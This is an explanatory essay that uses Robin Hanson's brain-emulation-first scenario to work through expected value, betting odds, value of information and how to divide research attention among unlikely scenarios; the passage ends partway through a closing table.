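# When an Unlikely Scenario Is Worth Studying: Expected Value, Betting Odds and Doubtful Premises

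## What the emulation-first scenario is and how likely it looks

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular scanned human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The emulation-first claim is that ems will be the first artificial minds with broadly human-level abilities, ahead of ordinary AI, which here means AI that people program or train rather than copy from a particular brain. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that this could well happen.

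Hanson later wrote a book about the world that would follow. Most of his critics expected ordinary AI to come first, so they doubted his world would ever exist. He replied that a scenario with only a modest chance of coming true can still deserve serious study. That argument applies to far more than ems, since it depends on the relationship between probability, stakes and attention. Ems are a useful example because Hanson worked out the scenario in unusual detail and other people have made numerical estimates about it.

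### What it takes to make an em

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained the idea to Horgan by comparing it to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. You can watch the program, guess how it works and write a replacement. Or you can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program without understanding it. An em would be a human mind running on an emulator. Hanson said this requires three technologies: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. None was good enough at the time, but he thought all three probably would be within roughly a century.

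Emulating a particular brain requires both scanning and functional modelling. Scanning records what is specific to that brain, namely which neurons connect to which and through what kinds of connection. Today's methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image every slice. Software then traces each neuron through the stack, with a lot of human correction, to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Functional modelling supplies the general rules needed to simulate the brain's activity from that diagram, which describe how a neuron of a given type responds to its inputs and how its connections change with use. Researchers work out these rules by recording neurons in living animals and by switching some of them on or off to see what the others do.

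A program can also imitate a person without being an em. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An em would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

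### Why Hanson expected ems first

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) starts its argument from the difficulty of AI. ("Upload" was Hanson's word then for an em.) The brain is one of the most complex systems known, so designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks there is. Computers as powerful as a brain could then arrive well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells, clusters of cells) behave without knowing how the whole brain is organized. Hanson thought that ordinary physics and biochemistry guarantee that a good enough model of each unit exists, even if it is hard to find. If someone measured every unit in one brain, recorded the connections and ran the complete model on a computer, the result should act like the original.

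He compared this to porting software to a new platform rather than rewriting it. Evolution and a lifetime of learning have put an enormous amount of detail into a human mind, and porting the mind would copy that detail without anyone having to work out what it is for. In 1994 he called the scenario "rather likely". He admitted in a footnote that his view of how hard AI is was based on nine years in the field, and that many AI researchers disagreed.

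*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) states its assumptions more explicitly. It assumes that engineers can emulate brains, copy the ems and run them at different speeds, but that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganize an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. It also assumes that ordinary AI is less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrive, which keeps em labor in demand for a substantial period.

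Hanson had rough evidence for that last assumption. In a talk about the book, he described asking researchers with at least 20 years in AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. This estimate extrapolates from researchers' impressions at a constant rate, so it would be too long if progress sped up.

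Two other weak points matter more. Hanson's porting idea came with a condition in 1994 that someone can port a program without understanding how it works, but must know the programming language behind it. Daniel Eth, who has published on brain emulation and used to be much more optimistic that it would come first, doubts that anyone will understand the brain's equivalent of that language in time. In a comment on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, he points out that neurons did not evolve to have clean inputs and outputs. They probably affect one another through many side channels, and an emulator would have to get all the important ones right. Emulation-first also requires a peculiar sequence of events, in which researchers learn enough about neurons to check that every part of an em works, but nobody uses that knowledge to build a brain-inspired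 AI first.

The other weak point is that there was another option besides porting and rewriting. Hanson pictured ordinary AI as software that programmers write and slowly improve. Developers now train systems on huge amounts of human text, so nobody has to write out what the systems know or scan a brain to get it. A trained system picks up some of the mind's accumulated detail from that text. Zanichelli and colleagues are surely right that this falls well short of copying a person. But Hanson's argument is about who does the work, and an employer who wants a contract drafted doesn't need a copy of a particular lawyer.

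### Premise, scenario and forecast

People who argue about *The Age of Em* often argue past each other, because four different things are in play.

Hanson assumes that ems come first, and he mostly does not defend this premise in the book. He told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that he was analyzing what the world looks like "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI".

The scenario is Hanson's detailed description of that world. He built it by repeatedly applying standard results from physics, economics and other fields. Where he had to settle a further detail, he chose either the most likely value or a simple one that made the analysis easier. For instance, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In the scenario, ems live in a few dense, hot cities, work most of the time for wages near subsistence, and belong to an economy that may double in size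 every few weeks.

Hanson does not offer the scenario as a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, such as "ems will do most of the world's work in 2100". In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch cites Hanson's odds of less than one in a thousand that his book is completely accurate.

Most of the book consists of conditional forecasts, such as that if ems come first, wages will fall to near the cost of running an em. Readers can assess these forecasts without believing the premise. In the wage argument, some em lawyer would agree to be copied as long as the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. Lenders would pay for the hardware, since the copy could start work at once and repay them. So copies would keep appearing and lawyers' pay would keep falling until it reached the lowest wage that any one capable em would accept. Whatever you think about neuroscience,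 you can object that governments might restrict copying. Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), grants the technology for the sake of argument and complains that the reasoning from it isn't rigorous.

Numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose someone gives the premise a probability of 3%. To turn a probability into odds, divide it by the probability that the thing doesn't happen: 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32. To go back, divide the first number by the sum of the two, and 1/33 is about 3%. Now suppose the same person thinks that, if ems do come first, there is a 50% chance that wages collapse as Hanson describes. (The 50% is made up for the example.) That is a conditional probability, and the chance that both things happen is the product:

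P(ems first and wages collapse) = P(ems first) × P(wages collapse, given ems first) = 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015

Multiplying the 3% by the 50% gives 1.5%. A critic who thinks ordinary AI will arrive first is disputing the 3%, while an objection like Caplan's applies to the 50% and would stand even if someone switched on an em tomorrow.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For the person in the example, a ticket that pays $100 if ems come first, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.03 × $100 + 0.97 × $0 = $3. By that person's estimate, the ticket is a good buy at $2, with an average gain of $1, even though the buyer expects to lose the $2 about 97 times in 100.

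### How far brain emulation has got

Brain emulation is much further along than it was in 1994, but nowhere near emulating a human. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. By the same standard, nobody has yet recorded the activity of individual neurons across a whole brain in any organism. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Most such recordings are also too slow to catch individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal.

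Work on wiring diagrams is further along. Researchers have about ten for the worm and complete ones for adult fruit flies, and the cost per neuron has dropped from around $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 in recent zebrafish work. In mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimeter, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

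The worm has only about 300 neurons and its wiring diagram was published in 1986, so the lack of a convincing digital worm is embarrassing. Researchers have built models that reproduce some basic worm behaviors in a simulated body. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) attributes the rest of the gap more to missing data than to a lack of computing power. The best recordings capture half the neurons in an immobilized worm and under a third in a crawling one, because it twists too fast for current tracking software. Where recordings are missing, modelers have to guess how strongly each connection acts.

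A model built from a good wiring diagram can reproduce some of a fly's brain activity. In 2024, a group at Berkeley built one from the connections of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain. When they fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies during feeding. The model also worked for grooming. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model cannot simulate flight, learning, courtship or song.

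At the other end of the scale, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. It did not emulate any particular person's brain, because the researchers had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. According to Schons, no existing model has all the components he considers necessary: a real wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, connections that change with experience, and the influence of hormones and of cells other than neurons.

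Schons, who led the 2025 report, now thinks that some readers of his essay will live to see a human brain running on a computer. He expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If that works, his optimistic estimate is that a first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. But the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could easily come ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later, as late as the late 2090s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, gives a similar estimate of a "few decades".

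Past projects are a reason to take the late end of that range seriously. Blue Brain, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, produced useful tools and data, but several of its goals proved harder than expected, according to the guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025). The field is also tiny, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

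Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from data on many brains, with no particular person's memories or personality. A generic emulation isn't an em by the definition above, and Hanson's economics depends on copying people who already have skills and work habits. So the late 2040s is an optimistic date for generic emulations, which don't meet his premise.

### What forecasters make of the premise

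Whether emulation comes first depends as much on how fast ordinary AI advances as on how fast neuroscience does. In October 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, and about 1,800 gave September 2027 for a weaker version. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to be hard for AI, 755 forecasters expected the best score before 2027 to be about 96.5%.

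Ordinary AI would arrive most of two decades before Schons's date in the late 2040s, going by the general AI forecast. The forecasters' own dates are even further apart. A year earlier, in October 2025, the median forecast of 173 people on Metaculus for the first full emulation of a human brain was November 2073. Metaculus also gives a range with each median, and the one for general AI ends in October 2036, before the one for emulation begins in January 2042.

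Ems could still come first, because both ranges leave out the tails. This would most likely happen if ordinary AI stalled, or governments stopped it, for several decades. Eth says most of his probability for emulation-first lies on such longer timelines. AI might also help neuroscience, but Schons doubts it will speed up a pipeline with so many slow physical steps by much, and any boost that has to wait for human-level AI would come too late for ems to be first.

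Several groups have directly estimated how likely the premise is. Hanson has bet money on it in separate bets with Joshua Fox and Matthew Barnett. Barnett asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the outcome of his bet in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. An older Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), concerns the first human-level digital intelligence of any kind.

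| Claim | Source | Probability | Odds | Forecasters | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson wins his bet that ems precede other human-level AI | Barnett | 3% | about 1 to 32 | 71 | October 2024 |
| Emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | Metaculus | 1% | 1 to 99 | 434 | October 2025 |
| Mind uploading happens before general AI | Metaculus | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 92 | October 2026 |
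| Emulation precedes every other kind of general AI | Eth, on Manifold | around 3% | about 1 to 32 | 1 | undated |

These figures are opinions, since there are no past cases from which to count how often ems came first. The four figures are also not independent, because three come from users of one site and some people probably answered more than one question. The wording differs from row to row, and the oldest dated figure is two years old, which is a long time in this field. Little can be concluded from the gap between 1% and 0.5%. The figures do support the conclusion that people who forecast this think emulation-first is unlikely, with a probability of a few percent or less.

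Conditional questions can give a very different impression. The Manifold market Eth commented on covers the chance of a successful upload before 2053 if no other human-level AI has appeared by then. In December 2025 this small play-money market stood at 38%. Eth's own answer was about 2.5%, which is his 1% chance that emulation comes first and does so by 2053, divided by his 40% chance that no other human-level AI exists by 2053.

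Multiplying the market's 38% by Eth's 40% chance of no human-level AI by 2053 gives a 15% chance of emulation-first by that year, five times his overall figure for any date. If the chance of no human-level AI by 2053 is instead 10%, which is closer to Metaculus forecasts, the same 38% gives less than 4%. So someone can be quite hopeful about brain emulation and still think emulation-first is unlikely, purely because ordinary AI is advancing so fast.

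Hanson conceded to Horgan that the em scenario may not happen. He held that a scenario deserves its own book if its probability is at least 1%, provided that the future merits a hundred such books. Some estimates in the table are above 1% and others are below it.

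## The expected-value argument for studying an unlikely scenario

Hanson has put his case for writing about ems in two slightly different ways. The 1% rule he gave Horgan applies only *if* the future is important enough for a hundred books about different scenarios. In a podcast interview from September 2016, transcribed in Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, he dropped the "if" and simply asserted that the future is important enough for a hundred books on a hundred scenarios "that have only a 1% chance". Written out in steps, the argument goes:

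1. The future matters enough to merit about a hundred books, each working out one scenario.
2. So any scenario with at least a 1% chance merits a book.
3. Emulation-first has at least a 1% chance.
4. So a book about emulation-first is worth writing.

Only step 3 concerns brains. A critic who thinks ordinary AI is far more likely to come first can accept every step, because a 97% chance of ordinary AI coming first leaves up to a 3% chance for ems.

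### Where the argument is weak

Hanson didn't explain why the number should be a hundred rather than ten or ten thousand. But a hundred is easy to accept, because books are cheap. If a book takes a scholar two or three years and costs $300,000 in all (a made-up figure), a hundred books would cost $30 million, which is very little to spend on working out what might happen to everybody.

The 1% threshold is tied to the figure of a hundred books. If no two scenarios can both come true, their probabilities add up to at most 100%, so at most a hundred of them can reach 1%, and the rule never requires more than a hundred books. But real scenarios overlap. Ems could come first in a world with one government or two hundred, so one could list thousands of scenarios that each have a 1% chance. A scenario's probability also depends on how detailed it is. Emulation-first might have a 3% chance, but emulation-first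 before 2070, with light regulation and an economy that doubles every month, has a much smaller one. Hanson applied his 1% to the bare premise. He gave the whole book far worse odds, which is fine as long as the book is useful when only some of its claims are right.

The estimates in the previous section run from 0.5% to 3%, so it's borderline whether the premise reaches 1%. Hanson could be more confident that it did in 2016, because he thought ordinary AI would need another two to four centuries at its past rate of progress. When the podcast's host, David Gardner, asked him which signs would count against his scenario, one he named was faster progress in ordinary AI, which would make the scenario "less relevant". That sign has appeared if the Metaculus forecasters who expect general AI around 2030 are roughly right. This doesn't make it a mistake to have written the book, since an author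 has to decide using the odds at the time, but anyone considering a second one would have to use today's odds.

The biggest problem is the move from "at least 1%" to "merits a book". There is surely more than a 1% chance that the most popular sport in 2100 will be one that nobody plays today, but so little depends on it that nobody should spend three years on the question. There is also more than a 1% chance that some technology nobody has thought of yet will have transformed the economy by then. A great deal depends on that, but there is nothing to analyze. Other scenarios may be important and easy to analyze, but everything useful about them would fit on ten pages. To judge whether a study is worthwhile, you need to know not only how likely the scenario is but also how much is at stake, whether studying it would produce useful results, and how much work that would take.

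Hanson himself made a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He said effort should be roughly proportional to probability, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences", but added that you don't really know how extreme the consequences are until you have explored the scenario. So he would list scenarios by probability, spread effort accordingly, and then tentatively shift some of it toward those that turn out to be extreme.

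The 1% rule is probably best read as a rule for when you can't yet compare the stakes of different scenarios and can rank them only by probability. But people can usually guess something about the stakes. For example, they could guess that cheap copies of human workers would matter more than a new sport without first writing a book about it.

### Replacing the slogan with a formula

The missing considerations fit into one line:

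value = p × q × G − c

Here p is the probability of the premise, and q is the probability that, if the premise holds, the study changes somebody's decision. G is the gain from the better decision, and c is the value of what the study uses up, including other work its author could have done in that time. The product p × q × G is an expected value like that of the $100 ticket in the previous section, because the gain arrives only if the premise comes true and the study changes a decision. Higher stakes mean a larger G, and a scenario that nobody can usefully analyze has a q near zero.

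Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 5%, G is $1 billion and c is $300,000. Then q × G is $50 million, and the break-even probability, at which the study neither gains nor loses on average, is

p = c / (q × G) = $300,000 / $50,000,000 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

| p | Expected gain before cost | After subtracting $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 | $200,000 |
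| 0.6% | $300,000 | $0 |
| 0.5% | $250,000 | −$50,000 |
| 0.3% | $150,000 | −$150,000 |

With these numbers, Hanson's 1% looks like a pretty good rule of thumb, and the forecasts of emulation-first fall on both sides of break-even. But both results depend on the values assumed for q and G. Cutting q from 5% to 0.5% raises the break-even probability to 6%, higher than any of the forecasts. Raising G to $10 billion instead lowers it to 0.06%.

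The forecasts of p differ by a factor of six. Guesses about q for a book like *The Age of Em* could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and hardly anybody argues about them. Most of the dispute over whether the book was worth writing has been about the factor that people know the most about. (The formula also gets into trouble when p is tiny and G is enormous, but a few percent and a billion dollars are nowhere near that.)

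Estimating q and G requires naming a decision, which Hanson mostly left to others. He told Gardner that people are too quick to recommend policies, and that they first need "the foggiest idea of what might happen if you do nothing". In 2016, a reviewer of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor went a little further, writing that even if the scenario is much less than 50% likely, it's worth asking whether people should be happy with such a world and what would make it better. For instance, a legislature might use Hanson's wage argument to decide who may copy an em and who gets the copy's earnings. If ems exist, that could well be a billion-dollar decision. But it's uncertain whether the legislators would ever hear of the argument, and whether they would have worked it out without him.

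The same reviewer points out that Hanson's analysis offers no advice on modest probabilities of huge risks. Ems with enhanced intelligence might be better at handling the risks of superintelligent software, but Hanson treats this as unlikely. He defends his premise by arguing that a small chance can deserve a book, so he can't consistently leave out the less likely branches of his scenario just because they are less likely.

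### What carries over if ordinary AI comes first

The formula assigns no value to a study whose premise is false. That's too strict, because parts of the em scenario don't depend on scanning brains. Gardner suggested copying an Einstein into a hundred or a thousand robots. Hanson raised the number to a billion and said the copies would do many different jobs, including physics and plumbing. Wages fall in his scenario because copying is cheap, and they would also fall if an ordinary AI system could do the same work and be copied cheaply.

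To allow for this, let r be the chance that some other kind of copyable worker arrives instead of ems, and s the share of the study's value that survives the change. Then

value = (p + r × s) × q × G − c.

In the table, the study lost money when p was 0.3%. Suppose that r is 50% and that s, the share of the value that carries over, is only 2% (these figures are also invented). Then r × s is 1%, the bracket comes to 1.3%, and the expected gain before cost rises from $150,000 to $650,000. After cost, the study has an expected gain of $350,000 instead of an expected loss of $150,000. About three quarters of the expected gain before cost comes from futures in which the study's premise is false.

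The size of s depends on the chapter. Hanson's ems keep human psychology, so they fall in love, get mad and lie to themselves, and much of the book is about how they would live. Very little of this transfers to ordinary AI. Even the wage argument changes somewhat, because it depends on what an em would agree to, whereas the owner of an ordinary AI system can set it to work without its agreement.

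The economics of copying might fit ordinary AI better than it fits early ems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one em running in real time would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour. No employer would copy an em at those prices to save on wages, so Hanson's scenario couldn't begin until the cost fell enormously.

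If most of the expected gain from a book about ems comes from carry-over to worlds where ordinary AI arrives first, then a book about copyable workers in general, with ordinary AI as its main case, would probably have been worth more. So carry-over can show that a book about ems is better than no book, but not that it's better than the more general one.

### A study has to be able to change something

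Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard gave it a short general treatment in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard objected that the information theory of his day dealt only in probabilities. He thought that no theory could measure how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker without considering the consequences. A bare 1% rule is flawed for the same reason, since it also leaves out the consequences.

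The definition compares two decisions:

value of information = (expected value of the best choice made after seeing the results) − (expected value of the best choice made now)

The first term is an average over all the results the study might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. If the same choice is best whatever the results, the two terms are equal and the information has no decision value, however surprising it is. Someone who won't change her job, her savings or her vote whatever she reads about ems gets no decision value from *The Age of Em*, though she might still love it. Hanson also wanted to show that people can study the future by consistently applying standard theories, and that purpose doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

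In an invented example, a foundation is considering spending $10 million now on drafting laws for ems. It gives the emulation-first scenario a 3% chance and, if ems do come first, a 50% chance that wages collapse. The laws would save $400 million if both happen and nothing otherwise. The expected saving is 0.03 × 0.50 × $400 million = $6 million, which is less than the $10 million cost, so the foundation decides not to fund the drafting.

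Now suppose the foundation could find out for certain whether ems will come first. There's a 3% chance that they will, in which case it pays for the laws and gains 0.50 × $400 million − $10 million = $190 million on average. If they won't, it does nothing. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.03 × $190 million = $5.7 million.

Suppose instead that the foundation could find out whether wages would collapse if ems came first. Half the time, it learns that they would. The laws then have an expected value of 0.03 × $400 million = $12 million, so the foundation pays the $10 million they cost, for an expected gain of $2 million. The other half of the time, it learns that wages wouldn't collapse and keeps its money. This knowledge is therefore worth 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million on average, even though the chance that ems come first is still 3%.

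*The Age of Em* explores what would follow if its premise came true. Critics who object that Hanson barely defends the premise are asking for a different study, one of whether it will come true. Hanson would leave that question to betting markets. He told Horgan that they should estimate which technologies are likely and when, and that theorists can meanwhile work out each scenario.

If the foundation assigns ems a probability of 1% instead of 3%, the laws are worth only 0.01 × $400 million = $4 million even if it learns that wages would collapse, so it keeps its $10 million. Studying the consequences is therefore worth zero, as it is for any probability below 2.5%. When people have to act today, a low enough p makes the study worthless because no finding about the consequences can change what anybody does. The formula p × q × G − c misses this because it treats q as fixed.

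The formula works better for a study that no one uses until ems begin to appear. By then everyone will know that the premise is true, so p is just the chance that ems ever appear. Most of the decision value of *The Age of Em* probably comes from this later use, since few people are about to spend $10 million on em law. But if the book is for decision-makers decades from now, perhaps someone should wait until then to write it.

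### Why not wait?

The strongest objection to studying an unlikely and distant scenario is that it is too early. Hanson himself has argued this at length, though about the risks of ordinary AI and not about ems. When AI Impacts asked him in 2019 whether people should be putting significant effort into those risks, his first reaction was that it probably wasn't the right time. He argued that people will know more later and that resources saved until then will go further. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction and invasions of privacy by the police. Building a field of research on nuclear war then would have been silly, he argued, because a field should be built shortly before it is needed, and if the timing is off by a factor of ten or a thousand, the effort is wasted.

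The formula can take account of this. Suppose somebody will do the study anyway once ems look close, and will do it at least as well. Then an early study pays only if the late one would miss the decision. Let w be the chance that this happens because the warning was too short:

value of studying now = p × w × q × G − c

With the invented figures from before and p at 3%, the early study breaks even when w is 20%. With p at 1%, it needs a w of 60%. The 0.6% break-even in the table assumes that w is 100%, meaning the study happens now or never. These calculations leave out any head start that an early study gives the later one, so they somewhat undervalue early work. Still, a study that looks worthwhile at a p of 1% can easily stop looking worthwhile once you account for the possibility that someone could do it later.

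Hanson agrees that sudden change would make w large. His main example is "foom", which he describes in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017). A small team finds a big improvement to its AI system, which then helps find more. Within hours to months, the system is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. If that could happen soon and nobody could say when, the only time to work on safety would be beforehand. But Hanson thinks foom is unlikely, so he puts a much lower value on working on AI risk now.

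His reason is that innovation usually comes in many small steps. In the 2019 interview he mentioned the best locomotives over time, where the biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement, and the citations of academic papers, which have a similar spread in every field. Small steps make an early surprise less likely. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in a single jump that is equally likely in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which Hanson agreed is high enough to act on. If it will arrive through thousands of small steps, it might take 10% more or less than two centuries, so there is almost no chance of it next year.

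*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds to a later version of the argument, in which Hanson uses the year 1500 instead of 1000. It calls the possibility of a very rapid takeoff "a huge crux". So both sides seem to accept that the case for early work depends largely on how much warning there will be.

But even gradual change can arrive without enough warning, because people can misjudge how close it is. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he told his interviewers that experienced researchers all agreed it wasn't close. The Metaculus median for general AI is now 2030. If that turns out right, someone who took his advice in 2019 and waited for clear signs would have had about a decade in total, including the time spent waiting, even if progress never jumped. Waiting only works if people have a reliable way to know when to start. Hanson, who was confident in 2019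 that it wasn't time yet, did suggest setting up a system to track progress and alert people when it was.

Ems should give more warning than ordinary AI. Researchers would presumably emulate a fly and a mouse first, and the LessWrong post estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 lab workers, which would be hard to miss. Hanson told Gardner that the whole age of em might last only a year or two, and that when things do get weird it will happen so fast that "you probably shouldn't try to time it". He recommended simply being ready. A book that takes three years to write would probably come too late if it were started after the first cheap em, so for ems w depends on whether people treat an emulated mouse as a warning.

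Hanson mostly didn't break his own rule by writing *The Age of Em* a century early. He said in 2019 that a small core of people should always be thinking about a big future problem, if only to ask whether it's time for others to start. For abstract thinking about what might go wrong with AI, he thought 100 people were probably enough and even 10 might do. He objected that AI risk took up far too much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future. That objection doesn't apply to ems. He told Horgan that people had talked about ems for decades, but that hardly anyone besides him had carefully worked out what they would do to society.

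The year-1000 example still applies to Hanson's book to some extent, since a medieval scholar couldn't have worked out the economics of factories either. Hanson answered in the podcast that the number of times the economy doubles limits foresight, and that people can see through a few doublings. At his figure of 15 years per doubling, a century contains about seven. The economy doubled less than once between the year 1000 and the Industrial Revolution, which he put a few hundred years ago, and it has doubled about 17 times since. So the em world is much closer to us than ours was to the medieval scholar, though seven doublings is still more than the few he said people can see through.

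The case for waiting is weakest for the part of the book that also applies to ordinary AI. If workers that anyone can copy might be common in the 2030s, by Hanson's own rule it's time to study how they would affect wages.

### An estimate that came out against

The same kind of multiplication can also show that something isn't worth doing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* applies it to spending $100 million on emulation technology before general AI exists. The author thinks general AI will almost certainly come first, so the calculation isn't about Hanson's premise that ems come first. In the paper's most hopeful case for ems, governments halt AI development worldwide, AI built before the halt helps researchers create ems, and these copies of trusted people make the next stage safer.

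He estimates that $100 million now would bring those ems forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. This helps only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the ems were ready. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and that ems take T months to build. The chance that it survives for T months and then collapses within the next Δ months is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT),

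which is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, that comes to about 0.9%. The real risk of collapse is unlikely to be the one that happens to make the nine days most useful, so he lowers this to 0.3%.

He then gives a 10% chance that ems are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that world politics allows a halt. Together that makes 1%. Finally, he assumes that getting ems in time would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a reduction of ten percentage points, which he considers generous. The product is

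0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

He concludes that the investment probably isn't cost-effective. The answer depends on the amount invested, because the first few million dollars do the most good. At $10 million the estimate is 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which he thinks might be good enough, and at $1 billion it is only 0.05. He calls the framework deliberately very stylized and says he used Claude, an AI model, extensively for the rough calculations. Several inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten.

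The chance that ems matter in this calculation is 1%, the threshold Hanson sets for a book. The project still isn't worthwhile, because $100 million buys only nine days, which will almost certainly make no difference. A higher chance of a halt would raise the project's expected value proportionally, but even raising both 10% guesses to 100% would leave the 0.3% unchanged.

None of this counts against thinking about ems, because the estimate is for building them. A book at $300,000 costs about a three-hundredth of the investment, and the LessWrong post presumably cost much less than a book. The post is also a study of an unlikely scenario, and a funder could act on it now. If it had a 1% chance of preventing someone from wasting $100 million, it was worth $1 million.

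## How to divide attention among scenarios of different probability

A book about ems can be worth writing even if we haven't settled how many people should study ems and how many should study ordinary AI. Hanson took up that question in *Idea Talkers Clump*, a 2016 blog post. He kept meeting people who were indignant that he was studying what they considered the wrong scenario. He estimated that ordinary AI was getting at least a hundred times as much attention as ems. He very much doubted that it was a hundred times as likely to come first, and he offered to bet at ten to one.

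Hanson went further and argued that thinkers should spread their attention across scenarios more evenly than the probabilities alone would suggest. Research has diminishing returns, because the first people to study a subject make the easiest discoveries. Even if ems had only 1% of ordinary AI's chance of coming first, he wanted much more than 1% of thinkers to study them.

He withdrew this second claim in a note at the end of the post. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about the returns to research for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had reminded him that if value grows with the logarithm of effort, the best division of effort is proportional to probability. If ems are 1% as likely as ordinary AI, they should then get 1% as much attention. Hanson's first complaint still holds under this rule, since at odds of ten to one the attention should also be ten to one, and he put the actual ratio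 of attention at a hundred to one or more. But returns can also diminish in other ways, in which case the first complaint can fail too.

### The general rule

Suppose that exactly one of several scenarios will happen, and that scenario i has probability P_i. A community of thinkers has a fixed total amount of effort and gives a_i of it to scenario i. If that scenario happens, the work on it is worth u(a_i), and the work on all the others is worth nothing. The community wants to maximize the expected value:

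P_1 × u(a_1) + P_2 × u(a_2) + … + P_n × u(a_n)

At the best division, nobody can gain by moving an hour from one scenario to another. So the value of one more hour, multiplied by the probability that the hour will matter, must be the same number λ for every scenario:

P_i × u′(a_i) = λ

Here u′(a) is the marginal return, the value of the next hour when people have already put in a. Now suppose that it falls as a power of effort, u′(a) = a^(−η). The exponent η (eta) measures how steeply returns diminish. If η is 1, doubling the effort halves the value of the next hour, and if η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Substituting this into the condition gives

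P_i × a_i^(−η) = λ, so a_i = (P_i / λ)^(1/η).

Since λ is the same for every scenario, the best effort is proportional to P_i^(1/η).

With square-root returns, people must quadruple their effort to double its value. In this case η is 1/2, and effort should be proportional to the *square* of probability. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, so η is 1, which gives Cotton-Barratt's result. Effort should be spread more evenly than probability only if η is above 1, which means that the value of studying a scenario approaches a ceiling, as it would if there were a limited amount to find out. With an η of 2, for example, effort should be proportional to the square root of probability.

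So diminishing returns alone don't support Hanson's second claim. He was right that researchers learn more from an hour on a neglected scenario than from an hour on a popular one, but the popular scenario is also more likely to matter. Suppose ordinary AI is ten times as likely as ems and already gets ten times the effort. With square-root returns, researchers would learn about 32% as much from the next hour on ordinary AI as from the next hour on ems (1/√10). But what they learn about ordinary AI is ten times as likely to be useful, so that hour is worth about three times as much. Shifting effort to ordinary AI would remain worthwhile until it got a hundred times as much as ems.

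| Odds of ordinary AI against ems | Best attention ratio, square-root returns (η = 1/2) | Logarithmic returns (η = 1) | Steeper returns (η = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | about 3 to 1 |
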